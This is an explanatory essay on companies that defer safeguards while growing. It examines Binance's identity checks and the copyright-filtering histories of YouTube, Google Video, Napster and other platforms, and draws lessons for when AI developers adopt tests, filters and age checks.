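# Grow first, comply later: what video and file-sharing platforms suggest about AI safeguards

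## What does it mean to grow first and comply later?

A company grows first and complies later when it leaves out a safeguard while winning its market and adds it afterwards. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance did this with identity checks. It opened in 2017 and for years let anyone with an email address open an account and trade, although US law required exchanges with American customers to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme. By August 2021, when Binance began requiring identification from all users, it was the world's largest exchange. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to federal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, its founder, Changpeng Zhao, knew that identity checks would put off some customers and told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness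 than permission".

Video and file-sharing platforms have a reputation for growing first and complying with copyright law later. Several grew by carrying music, films and television they had no licence for, and YouTube had effective filters only once it was big. AI developers now face a comparable choice about when to introduce pre-release tests, output filters and age checks, each of which takes time, costs money or drives users away. The platforms' history is evidence about how developers are likely to choose, and about what happens when a law requires such safeguards.

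The comparison has one large limit, which is that money can make good most of what a copyright owner loses. A US copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. When the AI developer Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books in 2025, it paid $1.5 billion for what Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, estimates at 500,000 works, or about $3,000 each. The settlement covered only registered works with an ISBN, although Anthropic had downloaded some seven million pirated books. Money cannot compensate someone who has died, and nobody can recall an AI model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) once strangers have downloaded them.

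Some people who recommend acting first have drawn the same line. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) quotes Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, who advised startups to press ahead in legally doubtful territory as long as the business was not doing something "morally egregious (e.g. killing people)". Platforms and AI companies do not fall neatly on opposite sides of this line. An AI company's copyright debts are payable, while Binance moved money for ransomware gangs, whose victims may never recover. The kind of harm is what matters, and when it is irreversible, even sincere compliance may come too late.

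### A test for the pattern

A loose version of the idea would fit almost any company, since nearly all of them add protections as they get bigger. A case fits the stricter version only if it meets three conditions:

1. The company knew of the safeguard and could have used it at the time.
2. The company put the safeguard off, and growth was a reason.
3. The company adopted the safeguard after it had secured its position.

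A safeguard is any measure a company takes to prevent or limit harm from its product, such as a filter, a licence or an age check. Deferral means putting off a known and available safeguard because it would slow growth. A company has secured its position when it has market power, meaning that users and partners cannot easily go elsewhere.

The evidence that Binance meets the conditions on knowledge and motive is unusually clear because prosecutors obtained its internal messages. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, then-Attorney General Garland quoted a September 2019 chat in which Zhao said Binance would have been smaller if it had blocked American users from the first day. It is unclear whether the delay benefited Binance overall. The company made over $1.6 billion in profit from US users and paid $4.3 billion in penalties, but it also kept its place in the market.

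None of the conditions requires a company to break the law. Binance did so by waiting, but a video site that puts off adding a copyright filter may not be breaking any law. This distinguishes the pattern from the closest concept in legal scholarship, regulatory entrepreneurship, which is Barry and Pollman's term for building a business that depends heavily on getting the law changed. Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber, which entered cities without waiting for permission and tried to become "too big to ban". The two patterns look alike early on, but a regulatory entrepreneur hopes the rule will change, whereas a company that grows first and complies later ends up with the safeguard in place. Barry and Pollman apply their concept to a line of business rather than a whole firm. It is useful to be similarly specific here, since a company may adopt one safeguard promptly and another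 years late.

The condition about timing selects for survivors. A platform that put off a safeguard and then went bankrupt never reached the stage of complying from strength, so counting only the platforms that meet every condition would make deferral look safer than it is. Any count of how deferral turns out has to include the companies that met the conditions on knowledge and motive and then failed.

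### Telling deferral from its look-alikes

Adopting a safeguard late proves little by itself. The company may not have known about the harm, the tool may not have worked yet, or the law may have been unclear. The company may also have launched in good faith, watched what users did and fixed what went wrong.

Ignorance is the easiest of these to check, because complaints, staff warnings and press reports all have dates. At Binance, for example, a compliance employee was joking in February 2019 about a banner to welcome drug money. The evidence on whether technology was immature comes mostly from outside the company, and includes whether vendors were selling a working tool, whether rivals of similar size were using it, what it cost and how often it went wrong. Size matters because a firm with ten engineers may be unable to run a filter that a firm with a thousand can. A small company that could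 not afford a safeguard did not defer it in the sense used here, but one that could afford it and spent the money on advertising did.

It is harder to judge whether a company is putting off compliance when the law is unsettled. The internet provider Cox kept serving subscribers whose accounts copyright owners had repeatedly flagged for illegal downloading, and a jury awarded the owners $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) recounts. Anyone relying on the jury's verdict would have concluded that Cox was dodging a legal duty. The law on AI is also unsettled. In June 2025 two federal judges considered AI developers' use of pirated books. One held that keeping a library of them was not fair use (the doctrine that permits some copying without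 a licence), and the other held that the piracy did not defeat the developer's fair use defence.

But companies can also benefit from legal uncertainty. Barry and Pollman observe that a motivated entrepreneur can often create a legal grey area, and they concede that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is breaking the law deliberately. Legal advice from the time would help, as would the company's conduct in countries where the rule was clear. Concealment is a strong sign, because a company that believes it is within the law has little reason to hide what it is doing. Over a year after Binance announced that it would block American users, an internal report listed 16% of its registered users under the United States. The next monthly report changed that label to "UNKWN", for unknown.

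Companies tend to explain late safeguards as ordinary learning after launch, and sometimes they are right. Instagram introduced Take a Break, a prompt that encourages users to close the app after a set time, in December 2021, but did not make it the default for teenagers until September 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post, Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, explained in court in August 2026 that "most teens didn't want it". Usage before the change was in the low single digits. This is consistent with a company that tried an optional feature and found it was not enough, but also with one that was content to leave the feature where few teenagers would switch it on.

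A second Instagram measure is stronger evidence of motive. Court filings allege that its parent company, Meta, considered making teenagers' accounts private by default as early as 2019 but dropped the idea because it feared hurting engagement, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026). That change also came in September 2024. Even if a court accepts these allegations, the case fits the pattern badly, because Meta already had enormous market power in 2019 and that secure position did not by itself bring the safeguard.

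Evidence of motive mostly comes from court cases. *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024) relied on newly unredacted court documents, and the Binance chats came out of a criminal case. So the best-documented deferrals are by companies that were sued or prosecuted. Without such records, we can often say only that a case is consistent with deferral.

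### When has a company adopted a safeguard?

The condition about timing depends on when a safeguard began, which can usually be dated from when the company announced it, when the company put it into practice, or when an outside body started enforcing it. Binance announced its block on US users in June 2019 while its staff were helping the most valuable of them to stay. Its identity checks were real, but existing users who had not provided identification could keep trading until May 2022, nine months after the requirement began. Outside enforcement began with the company's guilty plea, which put it under an independent monitor for three years.

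A company's practice can fall far short of its announcements even when it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An independent audit in September 2025, described by Malwarebytes, examined 47 teen safety features that Instagram had publicly promoted and found that fewer than one in five worked as described. The test therefore uses the date a company puts a safeguard into practice. Across an industry, similarly, a safety norm that every firm has published is weaker than one that most firms follow, and a voluntary norm can lapse when a competitor drops it. Laws also depend on enforcement. Barry and Pollman point out that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule is worth as much to a company as repeal.

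### Secondary liability and the safe harbour

Users commit most of the infringement on a video or file-sharing platform, so the platform's own legal risk depends largely on secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement committed by someone else. US courts recognise two forms. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it does not know of the particular act. Contributory infringement applies to a company that intentionally induces or encourages infringement, and for years lower courts also applied it to companies that knew of infringement and materially contributed to it.

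The Supreme Court set the outer limits of a company's liability for its users' copyright infringement. In 1984 it protected Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because the machine was capable of substantial non-infringing uses. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had actively encouraged users to infringe. The Cox decision of 2026 limited contributory infringement to companies that induce infringement or provide a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is no longer enough. YouTube and its early rivals made their choices under the earlier, broader rule and should be judged by it. AI developers now benefit from the narrower rule when their users infringe, but it doesn't protect them when they do the copying themselves.

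Congress had meanwhile offered platforms a way out. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created safe harbours, legal rules that shield a service from liability for what its users do if it meets set conditions. For a site that hosts users' uploads, the conditions in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* come down to these:

- The site does not know of the infringing material, or of facts that make infringement apparent, or else it removes the material promptly on finding out.
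- It does not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.
- It removes material promptly when a copyright owner sends a valid notice, and it has registered an agent to receive notices.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and carries it out.
- It accommodates "standard technical measures", meaning tools that copyright owners and service providers have agreed on through an open process and that impose no substantial costs on the services.

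The central procedure is notice and takedown, in which a site removes material only after a rights holder reports it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. The owner identifies the work and the infringing copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The site removes the copy and tells the uploader, who may send a counter-notice swearing that the removal was a mistake. The site must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damages.

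Under this arrangement, copyright owners have to search for infringing copies themselves. A site does not have to monitor its uploads to be protected under Section 512, beyond what a standard technical measure may involve, so a platform could host a great deal of infringing video, answer its notices and remain protected. In its 2020 *Section 512 Study*, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that the system had become unbalanced but recommended no wholesale change. US law therefore rewarded platforms for removing material on request and let them decide whether to filter uploads in advance.

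### Network effects and market power

Growth is worth more to companies whose products have network effects, meaning that the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct in a messaging service, where every new member is another person to write to. On a video site it is mainly indirect, because more videos attract more viewers, who in turn attract more uploaders. A safeguard that turns away some uploaders early on can therefore also reduce the number of viewers, making the site less attractive to other uploaders.

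AI systems have a weaker version of this. A new user improves a chatbot for others only indirectly, through data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by governments, describes how users' interactions supply material for retraining and fine-tuning models. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that this feedback loop can lead to a few firms taking most of the business, while cheap access to AI tools has the opposite effect by helping small firms enter the market.

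Researchers disagree about how secure a market leader's position is. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) argues that rapid technical progress prevents any developer from settling into stable dominance, although concentrated data, computing power and talent keep newcomers out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects AI agents to erode switching costs, the trouble and expense of moving to a rival. An agent can transfer a customer's files and rebuild the connections to other software, because it is easy to check whether that work has succeeded. It would find it harder to persuade all of a customer's friends or business partners to move at the same time. Chatbot users are mostly held by their files and software connections, while video platform users stay mostly because other people use the platform. An AI developer that waits until its position is secure before adding a safeguard could therefore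 wait a long time.

### False positives and false negatives

Automatic safeguards sometimes flag lawful or harmless items (false positives) and miss unlawful or harmful ones (false negatives). Stricter settings generally reduce false negatives but increase false positives. As an invented example, suppose users upload a million videos, 1% of which infringe copyright, and a filter catches 95% of the infringing videos but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

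| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing | 9,500 (correct) | 500 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
| Lawful | 9,900 (false positives) | 980,100 (correct) | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies about 99% of videos correctly, yet just over half of the videos it flags are lawful. Lawful videos outnumber infringing ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among lawful videos produces more flags than a high detection rate among infringing ones. If only one video in a thousand infringed, the same filter would flag 950 infringing videos and 9,990 lawful ones, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

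## Why did YouTube put off copyright filtering?

In 2005 YouTube's founders left up clips that they suspected of infringing copyright, partly because the clips brought in viewers. The reasons the site had no working filter for television and film until late 2007 are less clear. The technology was immature, and the companies on opposing sides of a later lawsuit disagree about whether YouTube also withheld it to gain leverage in negotiations.

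Most of the evidence comes from Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube and its new parent, Google. Viacom, which owned MTV, Comedy Central and Paramount Pictures, sued for $1 billion in March 2007. Each side obtained internal messages from the other, and in 2010 each asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. In its memorandum, Viacom argued that YouTube's founders had built a business on piracy and that Google had continued it. YouTube's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Partial Summary Judgment* disputes nearly every inference Viacom drew and quotes many of the emails at greater length. Both documents are advocacy, and the case never reached a jury.

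Two of Viacom's excerpts from the YouTube founders' emails left out context that changes their meaning. Viacom used an email from co-founder Jawed Karim to accuse the founders of emulating "notorious pirate services" such as Napster. Karim's full list also included eBay, Google and Wikipedia, and he was describing how popular he wanted YouTube to become. In another email, co-founder Steve Chen mentioned "truckloads" of adult and copyrighted content on the photo-sharing site Flickr, but Viacom's ellipses made him appear to be describing YouTube. An email that is still damaging in its longer version is therefore better evidence than one known only from Viacom's excerpt.

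### What the founders decided in 2005

Chen, Karim and Chad Hurley, who had worked together at PayPal, founded YouTube in February 2005. They opened a test version in April and launched officially in December. Neither side contests these dates, according to Viacom's (2010) table of its claims and YouTube's answers. The founders hoped to sell the company. "We'll be an excellent acquisition target once we're huge," Karim wrote that April, in an email quoted in Viacom's (2010) statement of facts.

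At first the founders received few enough uploads to check each one, and they rejected some. Among the rejected videos, YouTube lists clips from the television series *Charmed* in June, a Britney Spears video and baseball footage in July, and *Family Guy* in August. But the founders applied the policy unevenly. On 4 July Hurley wanted to reject a batch of Bud Light commercials, and Chen asked to leave them up for another week or two because they would drive traffic. Six days later Karim suggested that they "ease up on our strict policies for now" and keep copyrighted news clips. Hurley joked that they should save their meal money for lawsuits.

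YouTube had plausible, innocent explanations for both decisions. Advertisers want their commercials seen, and Karim, who was not a lawyer, believed that news clips were fair use. But Chen cited traffic at the time as the reason for keeping the commercials.

The most important exchange began on 3 September 2005, when Hurley complained that copyrighted material was getting out of control. Chen answered that removing it would cut traffic to perhaps 20% of its current level. Karim then proposed removing only what was obviously infringing. Chen replied, as Viacom quotes him, that the site would go from 100,000 views a day to about 20,000 or fewer. Viacom concluded that piracy supplied 80% of YouTube's traffic.

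YouTube reads the thread differently, saying that Chen's figure referred to the "stupid videos" Hurley had been complaining about and was a guess with no analysis behind it. The founders used that name for amateur pranks and stunts that circulated online, often with their makers' approval. Later in the thread, Karim recommended taking down whole films and television episodes, and predicted that views would not fall at all if they kept to that policy. Chen agreed with him.

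The fuller text weakens Viacom's claim that Chen was talking about professional film and television. It gives less support to YouTube's claim that the estimate had nothing to do with infringement, because even in YouTube's version "that stuff" comes just after a reference to "the potential copyright infringements". A person who films a prank owns the copyright in it, just as a studio owns the copyright in its films. The email is therefore good evidence that Chen resisted removing possibly infringing clips because the site would lose viewers, though it is not a reliable guide to how many it would have lost.

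Chen also described notice and takedown, the legal position that YouTube later adopted. The company could say that it did not know who owned a video, and take the video down if the owner complained. The founders' next step was hard to reconcile with that position.

Within five days of the exchange, Chen had added a button that let users flag a video as copyrighted. It lasted two weeks. On 23 September Hurley asked the others to remove it as soon as possible, because a flag might count as notice of infringement and make YouTube liable. "It's actually better if we don't have the link there at all," he wrote, since copyright owners would then have to send the notices themselves. YouTube kept using flags to find pornography.

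Hurley's worry makes sense because the Section 512 safe harbour depends partly on what a site's operator knows about infringement. If YouTube asked users to report infringement, the reports could give it knowledge that put that protection at risk.

YouTube's defence is that the flag did not work. Users flagged 53 videos in the two weeks, including clips of a parakeet and two hamsters and a Pepsi commercial. This undercuts Viacom's claim that YouTube dropped the flag because it worked too well. But when Hurley emailed to ask for its removal, he gave legal exposure as the reason, not the flag's poor results. YouTube replaced the flag by registering an agent to receive notices, adopting a policy on repeat infringers and giving copyright owners their own way to flag videos. The safe harbour called for or encouraged all of these steps.

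### What YouTube knew by 2006

By YouTube's count, users were uploading about 6,000 videos a day at the official launch in December 2005 and 25,000 a day by February 2006. In late November 2005, its staff stopped looking at a thumbnail of every upload. They still searched occasionally for well-known programmes and removed thousands of clips.

In February 2006 Maryrose Dunton, the lead product manager, went through the site's lists of most viewed, most discussed and top-rated videos and told Chen that over 70% were, or contained, copyrighted material. A month later she told a colleague that "probably 75-80% of our views come from copyrighted material". Viacom treated her figures as a measure of piracy, but copyrighted material can be on a site with its owner's permission. YouTube's list of popular clips for investors, for example, included one that Nike had posted and one from MTV.

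Dunton's attitude is easier to establish than the true share. An engineer offered to build a tool that would email copyright owners about new uploads, which would have taken perhaps a day or a weekend. She told him to forget it, writing, "I hate making it easier for these a-holes." YouTube answered that the tool was minor, that owners already had features that did the same job, and that it later introduced the tool.

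In March 2006, Karim, who had left the company, sent the board a memo urging it to remove "blatantly illegal" clips before anyone complained. According to YouTube, the board did not discuss the memo. The company did hire an in-house copyright lawyer and let copyright owners send takedown notices with one click. These changes helped owners who had found an infringing clip, but YouTube still left the searching to them, as the law allowed.

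### Could YouTube tell which clips infringed?

YouTube's strongest general argument is that its staff often could not have known whether a clip was authorised. Some media companies uploaded their own material for publicity without saying so. YouTube showed that Viacom had approved uploads through accounts with names such as "thatsfunny" and "jerseymouth1". It also found that Viacom or its agents had posted hundreds of the clips Viacom listed as infringing. Some remained in the case even after Viacom tried to remove such clips. Viacom replied that its authorised uploads were few compared with the roughly 63,000 clips it was suing over, and that nearly all of them came from official accounts.

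Other owners were undecided. The *Saturday Night Live* sketch "Lazy Sunday" became a hit on YouTube in December 2005, and Hurley wrote to the broadcaster, NBC, to ask whether it wanted the clip there. NBC took more than a month to say no, and YouTube then removed the clip. The official website for *South Park*, one of the Viacom programmes most often copied, had said for years that the show's creators did not mind fans downloading episodes.

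Searching by keyword would also have flagged many lawful videos. In January 2007 Viacom's monitoring contractor, BayTSP, searched YouTube for "Colbert" and found 400 videos, of which only 44 contained material from *The Colbert Report*. A filter built on that search would have been wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

This is a good argument against expecting employees or keywords to settle every case. It does not explain why YouTube left up full episodes that its founders recognised. It is also a weaker argument against fingerprinting, which reduces a recording to a compact signature that software can match against others. An owner can supply signatures for only the works it wants blocked, so YouTube would not have to guess which works those are.

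### Google Video screened uploads and lost

Google Video, a direct competitor of YouTube, made the opposite choice and had staff review each upload before it appeared. According to Viacom, the person in charge told a senior executive that reviewers stopped around 10% of uploads, about 90% of them for copyright. By that account, Google was rejecting roughly one upload in eleven on copyright grounds. It also had far fewer users than YouTube.

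A site that turns away one upload in eleven can lose far more than an eleventh of its views. In May 2007 Google calculated that the average YouTube video had 110 views, while those removed for copyright infringement had averaged 765. The gap probably exaggerates the appeal of infringing clips, because owners are more likely to notice a popular video and have it removed. But it suggests how a fairly small share of uploads could have drawn a large share of the views.

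Google's managers believed copyright policy was a big reason for YouTube's lead. After meeting Hurley in January 2006, Peter Chane, the business product manager for Google Video, reported that YouTube knew its enforcement was lax and planned to exploit this for traffic. Later that year he argued for "calling quits on our copyright compliance standards". He wanted Google to wait for takedown notices as YouTube did, partly because YouTube had popular clips while they were still topical, whereas Google took too long to license them.

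Others resisted. Ethan Anderson, another manager, listed ten reasons to keep screening. The first was that helping to distribute other people's property would breach Google's motto, "Don't be Evil". He also thought that Google should be able to win with better features and a better interface. David Eun, who negotiated with media companies, wanted to beat YouTube "but not at all costs". He wrote that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, had asked whether the company should change its policy "knowing beforehand that we'll profit from illegal downloads". Brin denied under oath that he said this. Eun also told a colleague that the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, favoured relaxing the policy.

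Some executives also saw a looser policy as a bargaining tool. In June 2006 Jonathan Rosenberg, head of product management, sent Schmidt and Google's founders a presentation that proposed threatening to change copyright policy to get media companies to sign licences. According to Viacom, Rosenberg had told Chane that the lesson of YouTube was to "play faster and looser" until a court objected or the parties made a deal.

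Google Video is the closest thing to a control group in this history, but it is only one company. Anderson's remarks imply that YouTube may also have had a better product, and we can't know how Google would have done with the same interface and no screening. The episode is stronger evidence that managers at a company with an effective safeguard blamed it for lost growth, and that several wanted to drop it.

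### Google buys YouTube

Google announced on 9 October 2006 that it would buy YouTube for $1.65 billion in stock. When the deal closed in November, the shares were worth about $1.77 billion. At that value, according to Viacom's figures, Hurley received about $334 million, Chen $301 million and Karim $66 million, while the venture capital firm Sequoia received $516 million on an investment of under $9 million. YouTube objected to this way of valuing the shares but not to the announced purchase price.

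Google knew about the copyright problem before it bought YouTube. Its team had classified a random sample of hundreds of YouTube videos, and the bank Credit Suisse used the results to value the company. Over 60% of views in the sample went to "premium" videos, which were those with all or much of their content copyrighted and those YouTube had already taken down. Credit Suisse estimated that about a tenth of the premium content was licensed. Viacom calculated from these figures that 54% of all views were of unauthorised material.

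That estimate is the most careful, since it rests on a sample rather than an impression, but it is less exact than it looks. The tenth was the bank's assumption, in its presentation to Google's board, about what share of premium owners would let YouTube earn money from their content in 2007. An owner might withhold that permission and still want a trailer on the site. Even so, the board could hardly have thought infringement was marginal, since the merger agreement put an eighth of the purchase price in escrow against legal claims, including copyright claims.

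After buying YouTube, Google did not apply its own screening to the site. According to Viacom, Schmidt told the YouTube team to concentrate on reaching a billion playbacks a day. YouTube continued to remove videos when copyright owners complained. Its one automatic block stopped users from reposting a file identical to one it had already removed, but users could get around it by shortening the clip slightly.

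### The arrival of filtering

Audible Magic had been selling audio fingerprinting since 2004. YouTube signed a contract with it in October 2006 and began using it in February 2007, while building its own video matching system, which became Content ID.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | YouTube introduces a copyright flag for users and drops it after two weeks |
| November 2005 | Staff stop checking a thumbnail of every upload |
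| March 2006 | YouTube gives owners a one-click tool for takedown notices |
| October 2006 | YouTube signs a contract with Audible Magic |
| February 2007 | Audible Magic begins checking uploads for some owners |
| October 2007 | YouTube launches Content ID |
| February 2008 | Viacom signs an agreement to use Content ID |
| May 2008 | Viacom supplies fingerprints and Content ID begins blocking its works |

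The two sides disagree most sharply about which copyright owners YouTube was willing to protect in 2007. Viacom alleged that YouTube ran fingerprinting only for companies that granted it a licence, and called this "high-tech extortion". During licence talks that winter, Google offered Viacom a package that it valued at a minimum of $590 million, including fingerprinting to block any Viacom works outside the deal. The talks failed, and on 2 February 2007 Viacom sent takedown notices for more than 100,000 videos and asked Google to use fingerprinting anyway. According to Viacom, Google refused.

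YouTube denied ever withholding the technology from an owner for refusing to license its content. It said the system was new and took months to set up with a few record labels, after which any owner could use it, including those that only wanted to block content. Viacom called the letter from Google's general counsel a refusal, but YouTube read it as an invitation because he had written that he was open to discussing Viacom's participation in tests.

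The internal record does not fully support either account. On 15 February 2007 Eun wrote that YouTube's new tools, including audio fingerprinting, "are only offered to partners who enter into a revenue deal with us", which is close to what Viacom alleged. Two weeks earlier, however, Dean Garfield, an official of the film studios' trade association, had told Viacom in writing that YouTube was willing to block any material registered with Audible Magic. Garfield later testified that YouTube had refused to filter without a licence, and that someone there had described copyrighted clips as a major lure for users. He could not say who had told him this, or when, so what he wrote at the time deserves more weight than his recollection.

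YouTube most likely offered filtering first to companies with licences, at least in early 2007, and some people at Google probably thought a licence should be required. It is impossible to know whether YouTube would have kept the other companies waiting indefinitely, because Content ID opened to all copyright owners eight months after Audible Magic went live.

Viacom also may not have lost much from the delay. According to YouTube, Audible Magic's database had millions of songs in October 2006 but no films or television programmes. Viacom did not supply any fingerprints until April 2007, and BayTSP had warned it that the technology performed poorly on anything but music. Viacom's better argument is that the service would have cost YouTube only $200,000 to $300,000, by Viacom's estimate, and that the studios' association had offered to pay for a trial.

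Viacom's date of May 2008 for wider filtering reflects when Viacom began using Content ID, not a change of heart at YouTube. YouTube had invited Viacom to test Content ID in June 2007 and to use it from its launch in October. Viacom signed the agreement in February 2008, choosing only to block or track its works, and started sending fingerprints in May. Paramount's chief technology officer attributed the delay to "internal considerations" at his own company.

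Viacom also linked the filtering to YouTube's turn from user growth to making money, but that turn came too late to explain why YouTube built its filtering system, Content ID. Hurley described the turn in March 2008, writing that Schmidt had changed his mind about YouTube's focus three weeks earlier. Content ID had launched about four months before Schmidt changed his mind, and YouTube says active work on it began in January 2007. The timing therefore doesn't support the idea that YouTube built the system because it no longer needed infringing clips to grow. Pressure from copyright owners and YouTube's wish to sign licences with them are better explanations, and both were present by late 2006.

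By 2007, YouTube could do without the infringing clips. It pointed out that its traffic kept growing after Viacom's mass takedown in February 2007 and after Content ID began blocking Viacom's programmes. YouTube offered this as proof that infringing clips had never drawn many people to the site. But traffic would also have kept growing if the clips had mattered a great deal in 2005 and very little by 2007, when the site had far more videos and a settled audience.

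### How the courts ruled

Judge Louis Stanton of the federal district court in New York ruled for YouTube in June 2010. He held that YouTube knew in general that users were uploading copyrighted material, but that the safe harbour depended on knowledge of particular clips. He said that requiring a site to police every upload would contradict the statute, and noted that YouTube had dealt successfully with Viacom's mass takedown notice.

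In April 2012 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the case. It held that a reasonable jury could find that YouTube had known of specific infringements. It also held that a site could have the "right and ability to control" infringing activity without knowing of each instance. The emails might have gone before a jury, but Stanton ruled for YouTube again in April 2013. He found no evidence that YouTube had known of any specific infringement of the Viacom clips at issue or deliberately blinded itself to one. He also found that it had not controlled the infringement, for instance by steering users towards infringing videos. Viacom appealed, and the companies settled in March 2014 on undisclosed terms, reportedly without any payment.

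YouTube therefore never lost its safe harbour, and it may have broken no law by waiting. The rulings do not show why it waited. Stanton asked what YouTube knew about particular clips, and a company can lack that knowledge and still prefer not to look because it wants to grow.

### Does YouTube fit the pattern?

Whether YouTube knew of a safeguard it could have used depends on the safeguard. It could certainly have kept checking thumbnails. At ten seconds each, checking the 25,000 videos uploaded daily in February 2006 would have taken about 70 hours a day, or nine people working eight-hour days. That was a real expense for a young company but not an impossible one, although by July the work would have needed more than twenty people. Checking thumbnails would also have caught only the most obvious copying.

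Music fingerprinting was also on sale, and an Audible Magic executive testified that the company could have served YouTube from the start. But YouTube says it was the first site for user-uploaded videos to license the technology, so it was not behind its rivals. For film and television, there is little evidence that anyone had a reliable system before 2007.

Growth was plainly one reason for YouTube's choices in 2005. In July and again in September, Chen gave traffic as his reason for keeping clips, and his words still mean this when YouTube quotes them more fully. Fear of liability was another reason, and probably the main one for removing the user flag. The evidence on motive is weaker for 2007. If YouTube did hold back fingerprinting then, it did so mostly to obtain licences, which would have helped the site grow but also made its content lawful.

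The condition about timing is the easiest to satisfy. YouTube was already the leading video site when it launched Content ID, almost two years after the site's official opening and a year after Google agreed to buy the company. It put off the crude safeguards that it had in 2005 partly to grow. The delay in matching film and television was due at least as much to the time it took to build a working system as to the aim of growing.

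## Did growing first pay off for other platforms?

Growing first paid off for some platforms and ruined others. Of eight well-known services that grew partly on unlicensed music or video, YouTube, Crunchyroll and Facebook are still large businesses. Napster, Grokster, LimeWire, Veoh and Megaupload all closed or went bankrupt, and Veoh did so despite winning in court.

Some services attracted many users and still failed. Napster had 26 million at its peak, and Megaupload claimed 150 million registered users. Judging the strategy by YouTube alone would be survivorship bias, because it would leave out these failures.

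| Service | Main growth | Copyright controls | Legal fate | Commercial fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | 1999–2001 | Filter in 2001, under a court order | Lost on appeal in 2001 | Shut down in 2001, bankrupt in 2002 |
| Grokster | 2001–2005 | None | Lost in the Supreme Court in 2005 | Closed in 2005 |
| LimeWire | 2000–2010 | Optional filter in 2006 | Lost in 2010, settled for $105 million in 2011 | Ended file sharing in 2010 |
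| YouTube | 2005–2007 | Audio matching and Content ID in 2007 | Won in the trial court, settled in 2014 | Sold to Google in 2006, still the leading video site |
| Veoh | 2006–2009 | Audio matching in 2007 | Won in 2009 and on appeal | Bankrupt in 2010 |
| Megaupload | 2005–2012 | Takedown tool for copyright owners | US criminal charges in 2012 | Shut down in 2012 |
| Crunchyroll | 2006–2008 | Removed unlicensed video in 2009 | No major ruling | Sold to Sony for about $1.2 billion in 2021 |
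| Facebook video | 2014–2015 | Rights Manager in 2016 | No major ruling | Still operating |

### Napster built a filter too late

Napster let people copy music files from one another. Its central index listed which users had which songs, but the files themselves moved directly between users' computers. The company knew that users were pirating music. Co-founder Sean Parker wrote that Napster needed to remain ignorant of users' names "since they are exchanging pirated music".

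In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the record companies suing Napster would probably win. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, then ordered Napster to filter out their songs. As Judge Robert Beezer (2002) describes the order in *A&M Records v. Napster*, a record company had to name the artist and the song, certify that it owned the work and supply at least one matching file name from Napster's index. Napster then had to keep searching the index and block every file containing that song. Both sides had to look out for misspellings.

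The filter blocked much of the listed music, but it checked only text, so users could get past it by renaming their files. In July 2001, Napster switched off file transfers to install a replacement that used audio fingerprinting. The new filter still missed some listed songs, and Patel would not let Napster resume transfers. She told the company that the standard was "to get it down to zero".

Napster had told Judge Patel that it could block 99.4% of the material identified to it, according to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's *Free Culture* (2004). If users tried a billion times to copy songs it had been told to block, a filter that accurate would still miss six million copies. The appeals court upheld Patel's order in 2002, explaining that Napster had to do everything feasible to block the works it had been told about.

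No court held YouTube to anything like this standard. YouTube introduced its filters voluntarily, while the safe harbour still protected it, and could improve them with the site open. Napster had to perfect its filter under a judge's supervision, with the service switched off.

By then Napster had little to bargain with. The record companies had already rejected its February 2001 offer of $1 billion over five years. An appeals panel temporarily lifted the shutdown order that July, but Napster never restarted the free service. It settled with songwriters and music publishers in September but could not get licences from the major labels. In November 2002 the software company Roxio bought its name and logos out of bankruptcy for $5.3 million.

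### Grokster and LimeWire

Grokster and StreamCast, the maker of a similar program called Morpheus, had no central index like Napster's. Their software passed searches between users' computers, so neither company could see which files people copied. Copyright owners had won nearly all their earlier cases against file-sharing companies, according to the Congressional Research Service, but two lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast.

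The Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in 2005. Justice Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relied on three kinds of evidence that the companies wanted their users to infringe copyright. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, and neither had tried to develop a filter. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

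StreamCast's own messages were especially damaging. Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued" because that would put the company in the news. StreamCast also turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.

The Court added that a company is not liable merely for failing to prevent infringement, such as by leaving out a filter, if there is no other evidence of intent. A missing filter could still help prove intent alongside other evidence. Grokster closed that November.

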